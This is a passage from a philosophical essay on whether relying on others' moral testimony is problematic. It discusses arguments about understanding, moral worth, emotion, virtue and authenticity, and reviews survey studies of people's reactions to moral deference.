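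So a decent, sensible person can find a question unclear even when people who judge such questions well don't dispute the answer. Lewis relies on the same possibility when he looks for moral claims that are neither obvious nor controversial, so his objection and Fileva's can't both succeed. If such claims exist, Sliwa can place Wedding among them and escape Fileva's dilemma. If none exist, Lewis can't use them to find troubling cases that Sliwa's explanations miss.

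Suppose, though, that good judges split six to four about the wedding. If self-interest has made Tom and Sara's own opinion worthless, they might still do well to ask a friend who is one of these judges, since even a friend slightly better than chance would be an improvement. Sliwa's unqualified principle that testimony is not a reliable source on controversial questions rules this out. She could say instead that controversy weakens testimony by degrees. But then Tom and Sara would have grounds for following the friend's advice but not for firmly believing it, and Wedding would be a weaker counterexample to a principle about moral beliefs.

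### The cases left over

Hills grants that the factors Sliwa identifies explain some of the puzzle, but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it. The cases that are hard to explain this way involve a person who wants to do right and has good evidence that her adviser is the better judge. Her question is neither elementary nor notoriously disputed, and she could think it through but doesn't. Google Morals fits this description if the app has been shown to be reliable over many years and the user asks about something less divisive than whether to eat steak. The repaired version of Track Record and the vote of nine against one come close. Howell's man with moral amnesia does not fit, because the belief he rediscovers is about abortion, and his former self was only one party to a long dispute.

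Sliwa could say that nobody can quite imagine these cases as described, because it is hard to picture someone consulting Google Morals without also picturing a company with its own interests, or a user who has stopped thinking about anything. That may be true, but it is a weaker kind of explanation than the one she gives for Suit, where the fault is plain in the story.

Covaci argues that deferring about art, or about what is good for your own life, can seem suspicious too, so the distinction between moral and non-moral questions doesn't separate bad deference from good. Davia and Palmira likewise find it plausible that deference is more suspicious the more central a subject is to your sense of identity, which would explain why religion and politics resemble morality in this respect. If letting a very reliable app tell you whether to have children is as troubling as consulting Google Morals,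 then Lewis is wrong to think that the moral subject matter is what puts us off. But it doesn't follow that Sliwa is right, because deference itself could still be the problem. Covaci thinks it is, at least when it happens repeatedly, and she objects to it on more subjects than most pessimists do.

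## How much weight the worry deserves as evidence

Sliwa's explanations account for many troubling cases of moral deference, but some of the worry remains. Lewis points out that pessimists can use what remains against moral advice itself.

### Running the advice argument backwards

The following three claims can't all be true.

1. Nothing is wrong with Tom and Sara's taking their friend's word about what is fair.
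2. Something is wrong with Eleanor's taking her friend's word about meat, and no other fault in her story explains it.
3. The two cases of deference don't differ in any way that matters.

An optimist can use claims 1 and 3 to reject 2, but a pessimist can equally use 2 and 3 to reject 1. Lewis says the optimist therefore has to show that our discomfort with Eleanor is less trustworthy than our comfort with Tom and Sara.

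How confident we are in each reaction matters. Suppose you are 90% sure that Tom and Sara do nothing wrong and 70% sure that Eleanor does, and you treat the two questions as independent. You then learn that either all three people are at fault or none of them is. Before you learned this, the probability that all three were innocent was 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that all three were at fault was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. You should now be 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%, confident that they are all innocent. If you had been 80% sure of each reaction, the answer would be 50%.

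But you also started out 63% confident (0.9 × 0.7) that Tom and Sara are innocent and Eleanor isn't, a combination claim 3 rules out. So someone who finds both reactions compelling has good reason to doubt claim 3.

The weak version of the advice argument is harder to reverse, because it doesn't use claim 3. A pessimist could insist that Tom and Sara must be doing something wrong because the No Testimony principle is true, but she would need a reason to believe a principle that allows no exceptions. Eleanor's case is only slight evidence for the principle, because it is a single bad case.

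One reason to trust our reaction to advice is that we have so much experience of it. Most adults have taken a friend's word on some moral question and seen how things turned out, whereas nobody has used Google Morals. Familiarity can also make people complacent, and they have been comfortable with many practices that were wrong. But the reaction to Eleanor may be biased too, because the people who report it in print are mostly philosophers. Their job is to think moral questions through for themselves, so they may dislike deference more than other people do.

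### Gillian's choice

In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) doubt that pessimism is the intuitive view. In their main example, Gillian works on pleasure cruises and runs aground on an island where the inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She will have to make a series of hard moral decisions with no time to think, starting with whether to shoot an islander who may mean her no harm.

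Gillian can take one of three devices ashore. Two will show her the moral beliefs of an expert, meaning someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. The third contains a pill that speeds up her reasoning, so she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached with plenty of time, though these are still less reliable than an expert's.

It seems obvious that Gillian should take one of the expert devices. But the pessimists Reisner and Van Weelden have in mind, who think an expert's word gives us no reason at all to hold a moral belief, would have to recommend the pill. She would then do wrong more often, and the islanders would suffer for it.

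The example also shows that such a pessimist has to make a controversial assumption about belief in general. Gillian's evidence and her concern for the islanders both favour believing the expert. To outweigh them, the pessimist needs moral reasons for believing something other than what the evidence supports. Reisner and Van Weelden think such reasons exist. For example, two sociologists who know the divorce statistics may have to believe against the evidence to promise sincerely that they will stay married for ever. But pessimists rarely present their view as depending on this assumption.

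Lewis's pessimism is easy to reconcile with the example. Gillian has no time and lives are at stake, so a pro tanto pessimist can tell her to take an expert device. Reisner and Van Weelden take no position on this weaker view, which they call plausible but "in a certain sense uninteresting".

A calmer version of the story would be a better test. Suppose Gillian has a quiet week ahead, and the pill would make her exactly as reliable as the expert. Many people would then prefer the pill, which suggests they see some value in reaching the answer themselves. But they might also prefer a pill that taught them plumbing to a device that told them which valve to turn. The preference supports the asymmetry thesis only if it is stronger for morality than for plumbing, and that is hard to judge without empirical data.

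### What people think of a friend's word

In October 2016, Andow surveyed 301 people online, about 30% of whom had studied some philosophy at university. Each person considered one kind of claim, either that a painting is large (a descriptive claim), that a painting is beautiful, or that an action is immoral. They imagined that a friend had told them this, then rated whether it was legitimate to rely solely on the friend in forming their own opinion, and whether they would know the answer if they did. They answered the same questions about relying on first-hand experience. The scales ran from −100 (completely illegitimate, or definitely don't know) to 100 (completely legitimate, or definitely do know).

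| Basis of the opinion | Mean rating for legitimacy | Mean rating for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, moral claim | −32 | −22 |
| Friend, descriptive claim | −1 | 47 |
| Friend, aesthetic claim | −48 | −38 |
| First-hand, moral claim | 31 | 37 |
| First-hand, descriptive claim | 47 | 46 |
| First-hand, aesthetic claim | 56 | 53 |

People rated a friend's word lower on moral questions than on a painting's size, for both legitimacy and knowledge. The knowledge ratings fit the asymmetry thesis well. Relying on a friend instead of first-hand experience made no difference to whether people thought they would know the painting's size, but it lowered the knowledge rating for moral questions by 59 points.

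The legitimacy ratings are much less helpful to pessimists. A friend's word scored 30 points lower on morality than on size, but first-hand experience also scored 16 points lower. The remaining penalty for moral testimony, about 14 points, was not statistically significant, though a larger survey might confirm a penalty of that size. Still, people were lukewarm about relying solely on a friend even for the size of a painting, so some of the unease about Eleanor may come from her relying entirely on one person's word, whatever the subject. Aesthetic testimony did even worse than moral testimony, so what bothered people wasn't peculiar to morality.

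Andow also asked how often people disagree about claims of each kind and how often they are deceptive about them, for instance by lying or posing as good judges. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the gap in legitimacy between moral and descriptive testimony, and perceived deception for about 35%. These shares can overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Neither factor reliably explained any of the gap in knowledge.

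This gives some support to Sliwa's suggestion that controversy is part of what troubles us. But the evidence is only a correlation, and people who already distrust moral testimony may be quicker to say that others disagree or lie about morality.

The survey found no sign that people distrust moral testimony because they think there are no moral facts. Respondents were more inclined to see a fact of the matter in the moral example than in the descriptive one. But the moral example was whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and the descriptive one was whether the Empire State Building is large. Andow warns that these examples may not be typical.

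The survey has more serious limits as evidence in the dispute over advice. The word "solely" makes the questions a fair test of full deference as Lewis defines it, but they don't cover a person who weighs her friend's opinion with her own. The questions also don't describe the action. A respondent who imagined a murder might have wondered why anyone would need to ask, while one who imagined an abortion might have thought that a single friend's opinion doesn't settle the question. Sliwa would expect low ratings in both cases, for different reasons. The questions also don't specify that the friend is reliable, which the No Testimony principle requires. None of the questions describes anyone like Tom and Sara, with a decision to make and a trusted friend to ask.

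### Eleanor learns to cook

Brick avoided some of these problems by using Eleanor's own story, in which the friend is known to be trustworthy and reliable. Her second experiment, with 893 people, tested whether people's lower opinion of Eleanor when she defers had anything to do with morality. It added a version in which Eleanor doesn't know how to cook meat well. A friend tells her to use a searing pan, and she either believes the friend or looks into it herself.

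People rated their feelings about Eleanor on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In the cooking story, the average was 4.94 whether or not she deferred. In the moral story, it was 4.81 when she thought for herself and 4.11 when she deferred. So deference lowered people's opinion of her only when the question was moral, which is better evidence for the asymmetry thesis than anything in Andow's legitimacy ratings. But her average when she deferred on the moral question was again close to neutral, so the worry is weak evidence against Tom and Sara.

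The two stories also differ in ways that could explain some of this result. In the moral version, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further", a phrase taken from Hills. The cooking version has no similar phrase. Readers may have disliked the moral Eleanor for refusing to think, and might have equally disliked a cook who did the same. The moral Eleanor also becomes a vegetarian on her friend's word, which is a bigger change than buying a pan.

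Andreas Mogensen argues that moral deference puts us off because it seems inauthentic. To test this, Brick asked people whether Eleanor was being true to herself. In the moral story, the average answer fell from 5.09 when she thought for herself to 3.59 when she deferred. In the cooking story it fell from 5.60 to 4.85, which still indicates agreement. The authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the effect of moral deference on people's feelings about Eleanor, after allowing for their own views about eating meat. But the influence could run the other way, since people who dislike what someone does may be more willing to say that she isn't being true to herself.

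Mogensen himself also doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives close examination, and if he is right, a worry based on it is poor evidence against deference. Brick considers several things people might have had in mind. They might value nonconformity, but that is hardly a reason to want people to hold different moral beliefs. Or they might suspect Eleanor of posing, meaning that she cares more about her friend's opinion than about her own values. Posing is a fault, but a person can trust a friend's moral judgment without it, as Tom and Sara presumably do when they ask who should pay for the flowers.

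The cooking story also raises a doubt about how much controversy explains. People can reasonably disagree about the best way to cook meat, as Brick points out, yet nobody thought less of Eleanor for believing her friend about it. Perhaps disagreement bothers people only when the stakes are higher.

### Adults and children in two countries

The surveys by Andow and Brick leave open whether the reaction is limited to adults in English-speaking countries. Li (2022), in *Trust and Skepticism*, studied 163 adults and 261 children aged four to six in the United States and China. Participants heard about two people who made the same kind of judgment, one by thinking independently and the other by relying on what someone had said. Some heard moral judgments about actions such as pushing or helping others, and the rest heard judgments about what was hidden in a container. Participants then said who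 had the better reason.

When the question was moral, American and Chinese adults chose the person who relied on testimony less often than chance, but they didn't when the question was about the container. On both kinds of question, American children treated relying on testimony and thinking independently as equally good, while Chinese children tended to prefer the independent thinker.

So the asymmetry isn't confined to American adults, and it may be something people learn as they grow up. That wouldn't make it a mistake, since people also learn to distrust flattery. But the moral questions were easy. An adult who needs to be told that pushing people is wrong resembles Sam at the lake, and Sliwa can say that her ignorance is what puts us off. The comparison also favours testimony about containers, because people can't easily work out what is inside a closed box by thinking harder. And people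 had to choose between the two reasons, so preferring independent thinking doesn't show that they saw anything wrong with testimony.

Another experiment in the same dissertation tested whether people would change their moral judgments on an adult's word. Li told 379 children aged three to five and 180 adults about actions with made-up names, such as "mibbing", that made somebody cry. A speaker then defended the action, either by saying it benefited the person who did it or by claiming the authority to decide whether it was good. The children became more willing to accept the action, but the adults weren't persuaded. This is weak evidence about whether adults dislike deference, since the speaker had given them no reason to think she was a good judge and was defending something that plainly upset people.

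Li and Kushnir (2025), in *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White*, found that children value people who approach moral dilemmas with humility, even before the children can resolve such dilemmas themselves. This suggests that people begin early in life to admire the attitude that leads Tom and Sara to ask for help. It doesn't show what people would think of the couple for believing the answer they get.

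### Two senses of "inappropriate"

Andow's participants were reluctant to say that a friend's word could give them moral knowledge. Andow sees this as a challenge to philosophers who think that moral deference gives people knowledge but is problematic for some other reason. One of them is Joshua Blanchard, who argued in 2018 that "inappropriate" can express either an epistemic objection or a moral or practical one, and that arguments about deference often depend on confusing the two.

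Blanchard uses the distinction to defend moral realism against McGrath's puzzle about why deference should seem odd if there are moral facts. He replies that realism implies only that deference can be a good way to reach the truth, and implies nothing about whether deferring is lazy, servile or unworthy of an adult. If our worry is moral or practical, it is no evidence against realism.

He thinks the worry is moral or practical. If there are moral truths and a reliable person states one, the fact that it is moral should not stop her listener from learning it. We also react differently to deference than to standard cases in which someone lacks knowledge. The driver among the fake barns seems lucky to us, but we don't think less of him, whereas we find fault with Eleanor when she defers. The leading explanations of what is wrong with deference also mostly appeal to moral and practical goods,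 such as autonomy and acting for the right reasons.

Andow's knowledge ratings are only weak evidence against this. His participants had no information about how good a judge the friend was, and he acknowledges that they may not have distinguished knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong.

Blanchard's examples are less persuasive than his distinction. He describes a man called Eleazar who asks a reliable friend whether two foods are both kosher, which seems fine, and then a man who asks whether men and women have equal moral status, which doesn't. No decent adult should need to ask the second question, so we may be reacting to the man's ignorance. A better comparison would use a moral question that a thoughtful person could find hard.

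The ambiguity also matters for the advice argument. When people say that Tom and Sara do nothing wrong, they may mean that asking an impartial friend is a sensible way to find out what is fair, and when they say that Eleanor does something wrong, they may mean that she should have made more effort. Both statements could be true even if the two cases were alike in every way that matters, so neither side could use one reaction to overturn the other. To get a real conflict, we have to ask the same question about both cases. If we ask whether deferring is a good way to reach the truth, Eleanor may be no worse off than Tom and Sara, provided her friend is as reliable on her question as theirs is on theirs. If we ask whether there is anything morally objectionable about deferring, most people's comfort with Wedding may not tell us much, because they may never have considered that question about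 the case.

### Comparing Wedding with Eleanor

None of these experiments included a case like Wedding, so they can't show which of the two reactions is more robust. A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run.

Participants would read about either Tom and Sara or Eleanor. In both stories, the people think about their question for an evening without reaching an answer, then ask a friend with a good record on such questions, who gives a one-sentence verdict. Half the participants would read that the people then worked out the reasons and came to agree, and the other half that they believed the friend solely because she said so. All participants would then say whether the people in the story did anything morally wrong, whether it would have been better to do something else, and whether those people now know the answer. Asking these questions separately would distinguish Blanchard's two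 senses and show whether people think that deferring is wrong or only less than ideal.

The experiment would need to be large. Brick's comparison of the two cooking stories used about 445 people and had an 88% chance of detecting a small effect of deference (0.3 standard deviations). To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effects of deference in one story and in the other, a researcher would need about 445 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,800 in all.

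If deferring lowered Tom and Sara's ratings as much as Eleanor's, pessimists would have some support for rejecting claim 1, because our comfort with Wedding would seem to depend on the story not saying how the couple use the advice. If it lowered only Eleanor's, claim 3 would be in doubt, and the next step would be to replace meat with a less disputed question to see whether controversy made the difference. Lewis would also want a version of Wedding in which Tom and Sara have no decision to make and are wondering about another couple's wedding from years ago. He should expect people to like their deference less, since the couple would no longer have the excuse of needing an answer.

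Deferring might also hardly matter in either story if Eleanor had spent an evening thinking first. Much of the worry about her would then have come from Hills's phrase "rather than thinking further", and pessimists would have little left to use against Tom and Sara.

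## What a deferrer may lack: understanding, moral worth, feeling and virtue

Tom and Sara may still be missing something, even if most people see nothing wrong with how they use their friend's answer. Pessimists have suggested that deferrers don't grasp why the answer is right, that they deserve less credit for acting on it, that they lack the feelings that normally go with a moral judgment, and that a better person would not have needed to ask. Any of these might make deference wrong, or only less than ideal.

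To compare the suggestions, suppose Tom's parents would happily pay a larger share of the wedding, but the money would come out of what they have put aside for his two younger brothers. Tom and Sara know this and still can't tell whether it would be fair to ask. Their friend says it wouldn't be. She is right because of the effect on the brothers, but she doesn't give that reason. The couple believe her, don't ask, and have a smaller wedding.

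### Knowing why it would be unfair

Hills thinks that deferrers lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Howell quotes her list. In the right circumstances, someone who understands why a moral claim is true can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is true;
2. explain why it is true in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reasons for it;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons;
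5. give the right reasons for the conclusion;
6. give the right reasons for a similar conclusion.

Tom and Sara could probably follow an explanation if their friend gave them one. But they couldn't draw the conclusion themselves, even with all the relevant facts. If Tom's mother asked why they hadn't come to her, they could only say that a friend had advised against it. They may be stuck again next year, when his parents offer to help with the deposit on a flat. A couple who understood why it was unfair to ask for the wedding money would wonder whether the brothers would lose out this time too.

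Hills concludes that because moral understanding is so important, we have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony. Sliwa finds this puzzling, because testimony can include reasons. If someone tells you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn both that it is wrong and why. We value scientific understanding too, and people rarely get far towards it without textbooks and lectures, though these may not be enough on their own.

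Suppose the friend had added, "It would be at his brothers' expense." This might make Tom and Sara see the unfairness for themselves, in which case they would no longer be deferring. Or they might take her word that the brothers' loss settles the matter. They could then repeat her explanation, but they might not know how large the loss would have to be before it mattered. So Sliwa is right that trusting a friend can lead to understanding, but it doesn't follow that people have that understanding while they are deferring.

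Howell and Sliwa doubt that understanding is as distinctive as Hills thinks. Howell suspects that anyone who really knows why a claim is true will already have most of the abilities on Hills's list. In a later article, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. A woman whose parents always favoured her sister might spot the unfairness to Tom's brothers immediately and still be very bad at explaining it. But even on Sliwa's account, the couple lack moral understanding on this question if the ability has to work without help.

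Howell uses several invented characters to show that understanding is not all we want from moral agents. One is a philosopher who has written an excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and another attacking it. He has to decide whether to take a healthy man's organs to save five other people, so he asks Google Morals which theory is true. It answers "utilitarianism", and he concludes that he should take the organs. If utilitarianism is true, he understands why his answer is right and can explain it better than most of us could. Yet something still seems wrong with him. Another character, Ursula, has no moral theories and is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and responds to people with the right feelings. Howell finds her very admirable, even though she fails several of Hills's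 tests.

Fileva's objection is more damaging, because nearly everyone relies on moral intuitions they can't explain. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five. Philosophers have struggled to explain the moral difference, but few think we should stop relying on such intuitions until someone does. Similarly, if Sara had just felt that it would be unfair to ask Tom's parents, nobody would have told her to ignore the feeling until she could explain it. Yet she would have understood the unfairness no better than she does after hearing her friend's answer. If a lack of understanding made deference wrong, it would make a lot of ordinary moral judgment wrong too.

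Hills could reply that Sara's intuition is at least her own response to the brothers' situation, even if she can't put it into words. That may be an important difference, but it means the deferrer's problem is that she isn't responding to the reasons at all, rather than that she lacks an explanation.

Tom and Sara would be better off with the understanding they lack, so their deference is less than ideal. But, like Enoch after his vote, they can still try to work out the reasons. If they never try, we might criticise them for a lack of curiosity, but they could have deferred without that fault.

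### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

A student who refrains from cheating only because he thinks he would be caught does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Philosophers say his action lacks moral worth. Hills and McGrath argue that deferrers have a milder version of the same problem, because they don't act for the reasons that make their actions right. McGrath says that acting on the belief that something is right, without understanding why, "detracts from the status" of the action. Tom and Sara, for example, do right by his brothers without thinking about them.

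Howell thinks this does not show that a deferrer acts for the wrong reason. Two children, Sally and Bobby, learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said that lying is wrong, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. The priest is the source of Sally's knowledge, but not her reason for being honest. Similarly, the couple's reason for not asking can be that asking would be unfair, even though they know this only from their friend.

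Philosophers disagree about whether such a reason is good enough. Some think that people earn full credit by doing what is right because it is right, so Tom and Sara qualify if they care about doing right and know what it is. Others think that people must be moved by whatever makes the action right, such as the pain it will spare someone. This view counts against Eleanor, because her friend told her only that eating meat is "wrong", and an act's being wrong isn't what makes it wrong. It is more favorable to Tom and Sara, because the unfairness of asking is plausibly what makes asking wrong. Many people act out of fairness without being able to say what fairness consists in, and we don't usually give them less credit for it. That is a reply to a critic who could insist that Tom and Sara also need to know what makes asking unfair.

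Sliwa doubts that moral worth requires understanding, but she argues that deference would be compatible with moral worth even if it did. Tom and Sara are uncertain, so they have a moral reason to settle the question in the way most likely to get it right. They ask their friend because they reasonably believe she is a better judge. So in asking and believing her, they do the right thing for the right reason, and they understand why it is right. They would deserve blame for ignoring an answer they thought was reliable, and even more blame if they ignored it to get the moral credit for deciding on their own.

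Hills and McGrath could accept all of this, because they are concerned with the action that follows the advice. Sliwa replies that if this action lacks full moral worth, the obstacle is the person's ignorance, not the testimony. She returns to Sam, who phoned a friend to find out whether to save a drowning child. Suppose he had known that his friend was more likely to get the answer right, but hadn't phoned, and had happened to work out on his own that he should jump in. He would have taken a risk with the child's life, and it isn't clear that his action would have deserved more credit. Sliwa thinks worrying about whether Sam gets full credit is as strange as worrying about whether a poor swimmer gets full credit for a rescue when she calls to a friend to jump in.

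Her reply is most convincing when the person can't do better than defer. If Tom and Sara could have recognised the unfairness after another ten minutes' thought, then by deferring they gave up a chance to act with full moral worth. But it would be odd for them to regret this very much, because Tom's brothers get the same money either way. If the couple put off the decision in order to deserve more credit for it, they would be thinking about themselves when they should be thinking about his brothers.

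### Whether credit comes in degrees

Suppose four people each give £500 to a charity that pays for cataract operations. Nora gives because her boss is watching. Oliver gives because he wants to do what is right and a friend he trusts says he ought to give, though he has no idea why he should. Pam gives because she wants to help people see again, but she has only her friend's word that she has a duty to help. Quentin gives for the same reason as Pam, and he also understands why he has a duty to help.

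If an action had either full moral worth or none, and full worth required understanding, only Quentin would earn any credit. Oliver would earn no more than Nora, which is hard to believe. He would have kept his money if he had learned that giving it was wrong, while she would have given it anyway to please her boss. It is more natural to say that everyone but Nora deserves some credit, and that Oliver deserves less than Pam and Quentin, who deserve about the same. Many deferrers resemble Pam, because they know and care about some of the reasons for what they do. Tom and Sara are probably between Oliver and Pam. They care about fairness and know what Tom's brothers would lose, but they haven't connected the two.

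Credit depends on more than understanding. If Oliver and Quentin each give £500, and that is a month's food for Oliver but small change for Quentin, many people will admire Oliver's gift more. So an action based on deference can have less moral worth in one respect than the action of someone who thought it through alone, and still be more admirable overall.

Deferrers might even deserve full credit. *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains* (Markovits 2012) starts from the view that an action has moral worth if and only if the person performs it for the reasons why it is right. Sliwa reports that Markovits defends the moral worth of acting on testimony by arguing that testimony is itself one of those reasons.

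This is more plausible as a claim about what the couple ought to do given their evidence than as a claim about what makes asking unfair, since asking Tom's parents for more would be unfair whatever the friend said. When a doctor prescribes a drug because of a blood test, the test result doesn't make the patient ill, but it is part of what makes prescribing the drug the right decision. Similarly, the friend's answer may be part of what makes it right for Tom and Sara not to ask.

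A pessimist can reply that the doctor learns from the blood test what is wrong with the patient, while the couple don't learn from their friend's answer what is wrong with asking. This is a good reason to think that something is missing, but not that their action is worthless. Markovits also holds that moral worth is only one important kind of goodness. If so, people who are uneasy about a deferrer may be noticing that she isn't wise, which is compatible with her action having full moral worth.

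### When the feelings don't follow

In *Moral Deference*, Enoch explains the worry about deference in terms of the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments. These emotions are normally about right and wrong *de re*, meaning that they are about the particular things that are right or wrong, such as Tom's brothers losing money. Deferrers may be able to have only emotions about right and wrong *de dicto*, such as minding only that something unfair is going on, whatever it is.

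Enoch adds that we are uneasy about opaque moral evidence in general, not only about what other people tell us. Evidence is opaque if it indicates that an act is wrong without showing why. This fits Howell's man with moral amnesia, who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. He isn't relying on anyone else, but his discovery gives him nothing in particular to feel strongly about.

Fletcher develops a similar explanation, starting from how strange it sounds to report that you have deferred on a moral question. If someone asks where the stadium is, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a good answer, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. Fletcher doubts that a concern for moral understanding can explain why we so rarely defer in this way, because too few people care about developing their understanding or earning moral credit.

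He suggests instead that it is at least difficult to form moral sentiments, such as guilt, anger and resentment, solely because of what someone says. We have these feelings in response to features of an action or a person, we experience them as deserved, and we have limited control over them. If you learn only that a friend's cousin did something immoral, you can believe it, but you don't know enough to be angry. If you have always thought the death penalty permissible and a reliable friend says it is wrong, you may take her word for it and still feel no anger towards the people who carry it out.

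Fletcher thinks philosophers with different views about what moral judgment is can use this explanation. Some think moral judgments consist wholly or partly of sentiments. If they are right, a deferrer without the sentiments may not have made a moral judgment. A realist can say instead that judging an act to be wrong means believing that a feeling such as resentment would be a fitting response to it. Tom and Sara can have this belief, but it may not match what they feel. They now think they should feel guilty if they ask his parents for more, but they feel only disappointment that they can't afford the band.

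The explanation also applies outside morality. It is odd to call a painting beautiful only because Ruth said so, and Fletcher expects the same to be true of calling something disgusting, shameful or lovable. It isn't odd to rely on Ruth for the meaning of a Spanish word, because we aren't supposed to have any particular feeling about what the word means.

Fileva objects that people often make moral judgments without the matching emotions, and that we don't think they are doing anything wrong. Someone can read about a calamity in a distant country and conclude for good reasons that it is terrible, without feeling distressed. Fletcher himself mentions people who convince themselves that eating meat is wrong but can't bring themselves to blame anyone who eats it. They have the same mismatch as Tom and Sara, although they did their own thinking. So the mismatch can't be what makes deference wrong,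 if anything does.

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that testimony can justify feelings as well as beliefs. Suppose Wei, whom you know to be highly reliable, reports seeing someone do something wrong, and you disapprove of the act. You would have had less reason to disapprove if Wei had reported only that someone did something, or if the report had come from someone less reliable. So Wei's testimony must give you some reason to disapprove, and an extremely reliable witness who called the act monstrous would give you a much stronger one. Wodak concludes that disapproval based on testimony can be fully justified.

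Having a good reason for a feeling doesn't guarantee that you will have it. Wodak also focuses on approval and disapproval, which are less specific than guilt or blame. Fletcher could therefore accept some of Wodak's argument and still hold that the richer moral sentiments are hard to form from testimony. But feelings do seem to follow testimony often. If a friend you trust tells you that your new neighbour once did something vile, you will probably find it harder to be friendly to him, even if she won't say what it was. Similarly, Tom and Sara may feel uncomfortable about asking his parents once they hear that it would be unfair.

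If it doesn't, the couple are missing a feeling that fair people would have, which is less than ideal. But they have treated his family fairly, and it would be harsh to say that they did wrong because they didn't feel bad enough about the alternative. Fletcher doesn't claim that they did wrong. He tries to explain why moral deference *seems* problematic, and he leaves open the possibility that it isn't.

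### A good decision by an imperfect person

Howell thinks that deferring can be the best thing to do and still reveal something less than ideal about the person who defers. He compares this to using a flathead screwdriver because it is the only one available, which is right even though a Phillips would have been better. He thinks the problem is with the deferrer, rather than with her deferring or what she does as a result.

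His account relies on a roughly Aristotelian view of virtue, as a reliable disposition to act, feel and think in certain ways that support one another. A man who gives money away but feels a selfish pang each time isn't fully generous. Fair people notice when someone else stands to lose, care about it, and act accordingly. Tom and Sara acted as fair people would, but the fairness that produced the decision was mostly their friend's. Howell would credit them with another virtue, because they wanted the right answer and were good at finding it.

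Deference can also leave a belief isolated from the rest of a person's moral outlook. A month after the wedding, Tom and Sara might let his parents pay for an expensive honeymoon without noticing that this money also comes from his brothers' share. They would probably have noticed if they had worked out for themselves why it was unfair to ask for the wedding money. Howell points out that people usually reason about morality by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until they fit together. That is hard to do with a belief if you don't know what supports it.

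Hills also thinks that deferrers fall short of virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp defends a related argument that relying on testimony is inconsistent with exercising true practical wisdom, the virtue of judging well what to do in particular situations. He is replying to Lillehammer, who in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (2014) doubts that such reliance is always objectionable and denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle. Crisp answers, much as Lewis does, that pessimism is best understood as the claim that such reliance is pro tanto bad.

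Howell can value feelings and still agree with Kant that an action done without sympathy can have genuine moral worth. Kant's example is a man whose own sorrows have extinguished his sympathy for others but who helps them anyway, purely from duty. Howell is assessing the man rather than the action, and he thinks it would be better if the man also felt some sympathy, if only because he would then be more likely to keep helping.

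Fileva objects that a way of forming moral beliefs isn't necessarily inappropriate just because a wise person would do it better. People often trust gut feelings they can't defend, and we accept this even though fully virtuous people don't judge that way. Howell can agree that deferring isn't always inappropriate, since he claims only that a deferrer is less than ideal. But he has to explain why we mind deference more than gut feelings. He could say that a gut feeling at least comes from the person's own character. That seems right, but the answer is less convincing for people who need advice than for people with good characters.

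It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from deferring. If the couple's uncertainty about asking Tom's parents shows that they aren't perfectly fair, they weren't perfectly fair before they spoke to their friend, and tossing a coin wouldn't have made them so. Isolation is more plausibly a drawback of deference itself, but an isolated belief doesn't have to stay isolated. Now that Tom and Sara believe it would be unfair to ask, they may start to wonder why, and the next time his parents offer them money, they may think of his brothers. Howell accepts that deferring helps children become moral agents, and there is no obvious reason it can't help an adult improve. So virtue gives Tom and Sara a reason to think further about their friend's answer, but not to reject it.

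### Whose belief is it?

Some critics think that a moral belief you take from someone else isn't really your own. They might mean that you have given up your autonomy, but Howell doubts this, because Tom and Sara freely chose to ask their friend and could have ignored her. Fileva adds that people who choose whom to trust keep an indirect kind of autonomy. They give up the direct kind, which requires judging by your own grasp of the reasons, but so does anyone who takes a chemist's word about glucose or follows an intuition she can't explain.

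Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, appeals to authenticity, the ideal of being true to yourself. He suggests that your moral beliefs are part of who you are in a way that most of your other beliefs are not. Changing your mind about whether it is acceptable to lie to your family changes you in a more important way than changing your mind about which tree is an elm. If you did so only because a friend told you to, you may seem to be living by her values instead of your own. This would explain why deference bothers us more on moral questions. Mogensen's concern differs from Skarsaune's concern about authentic interaction, because the problem would remain even if nobody else ever saw how you behaved.

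Fileva replies that moral values easily override authenticity. Being true to yourself is no excuse for treating people badly, and she thinks authenticity matters only once you have met the demands of morality. So authenticity can't explain why we shouldn't defer systematically if that would give us the best chance of getting moral questions right. If she is right, authenticity doesn't give Tom and Sara even a weak reason to ignore their friend, because they are still trying to find out whether morality allows them to ask for the money.

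Mogensen himself has doubts about the ideal, but Brick (2022), in *Recovering Authenticity*, defends a revised theory meant to avoid the objections to earlier versions. Brick also uses it to explain other puzzles, such as why we seem to need to see an artwork for ourselves before judging it, however reliable the critics are, and why we praise novels for teaching us things we already believed.

Even if authenticity is valuable, Tom and Sara may not have given it up. They were inclined to think that asking would be fair, partly because they wanted the money, and it isn't obvious that they would have been truer to themselves by acting on that inclination. Their concern for fairness is at least as much a part of who they are, and it is why they asked their friend. The objection has more force against what Howell calls foundational deference, because someone who takes his values from other people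 can't say that he is only using their judgment to live up to his own values.

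## Weaker forms of pessimism that accept the counterexamples

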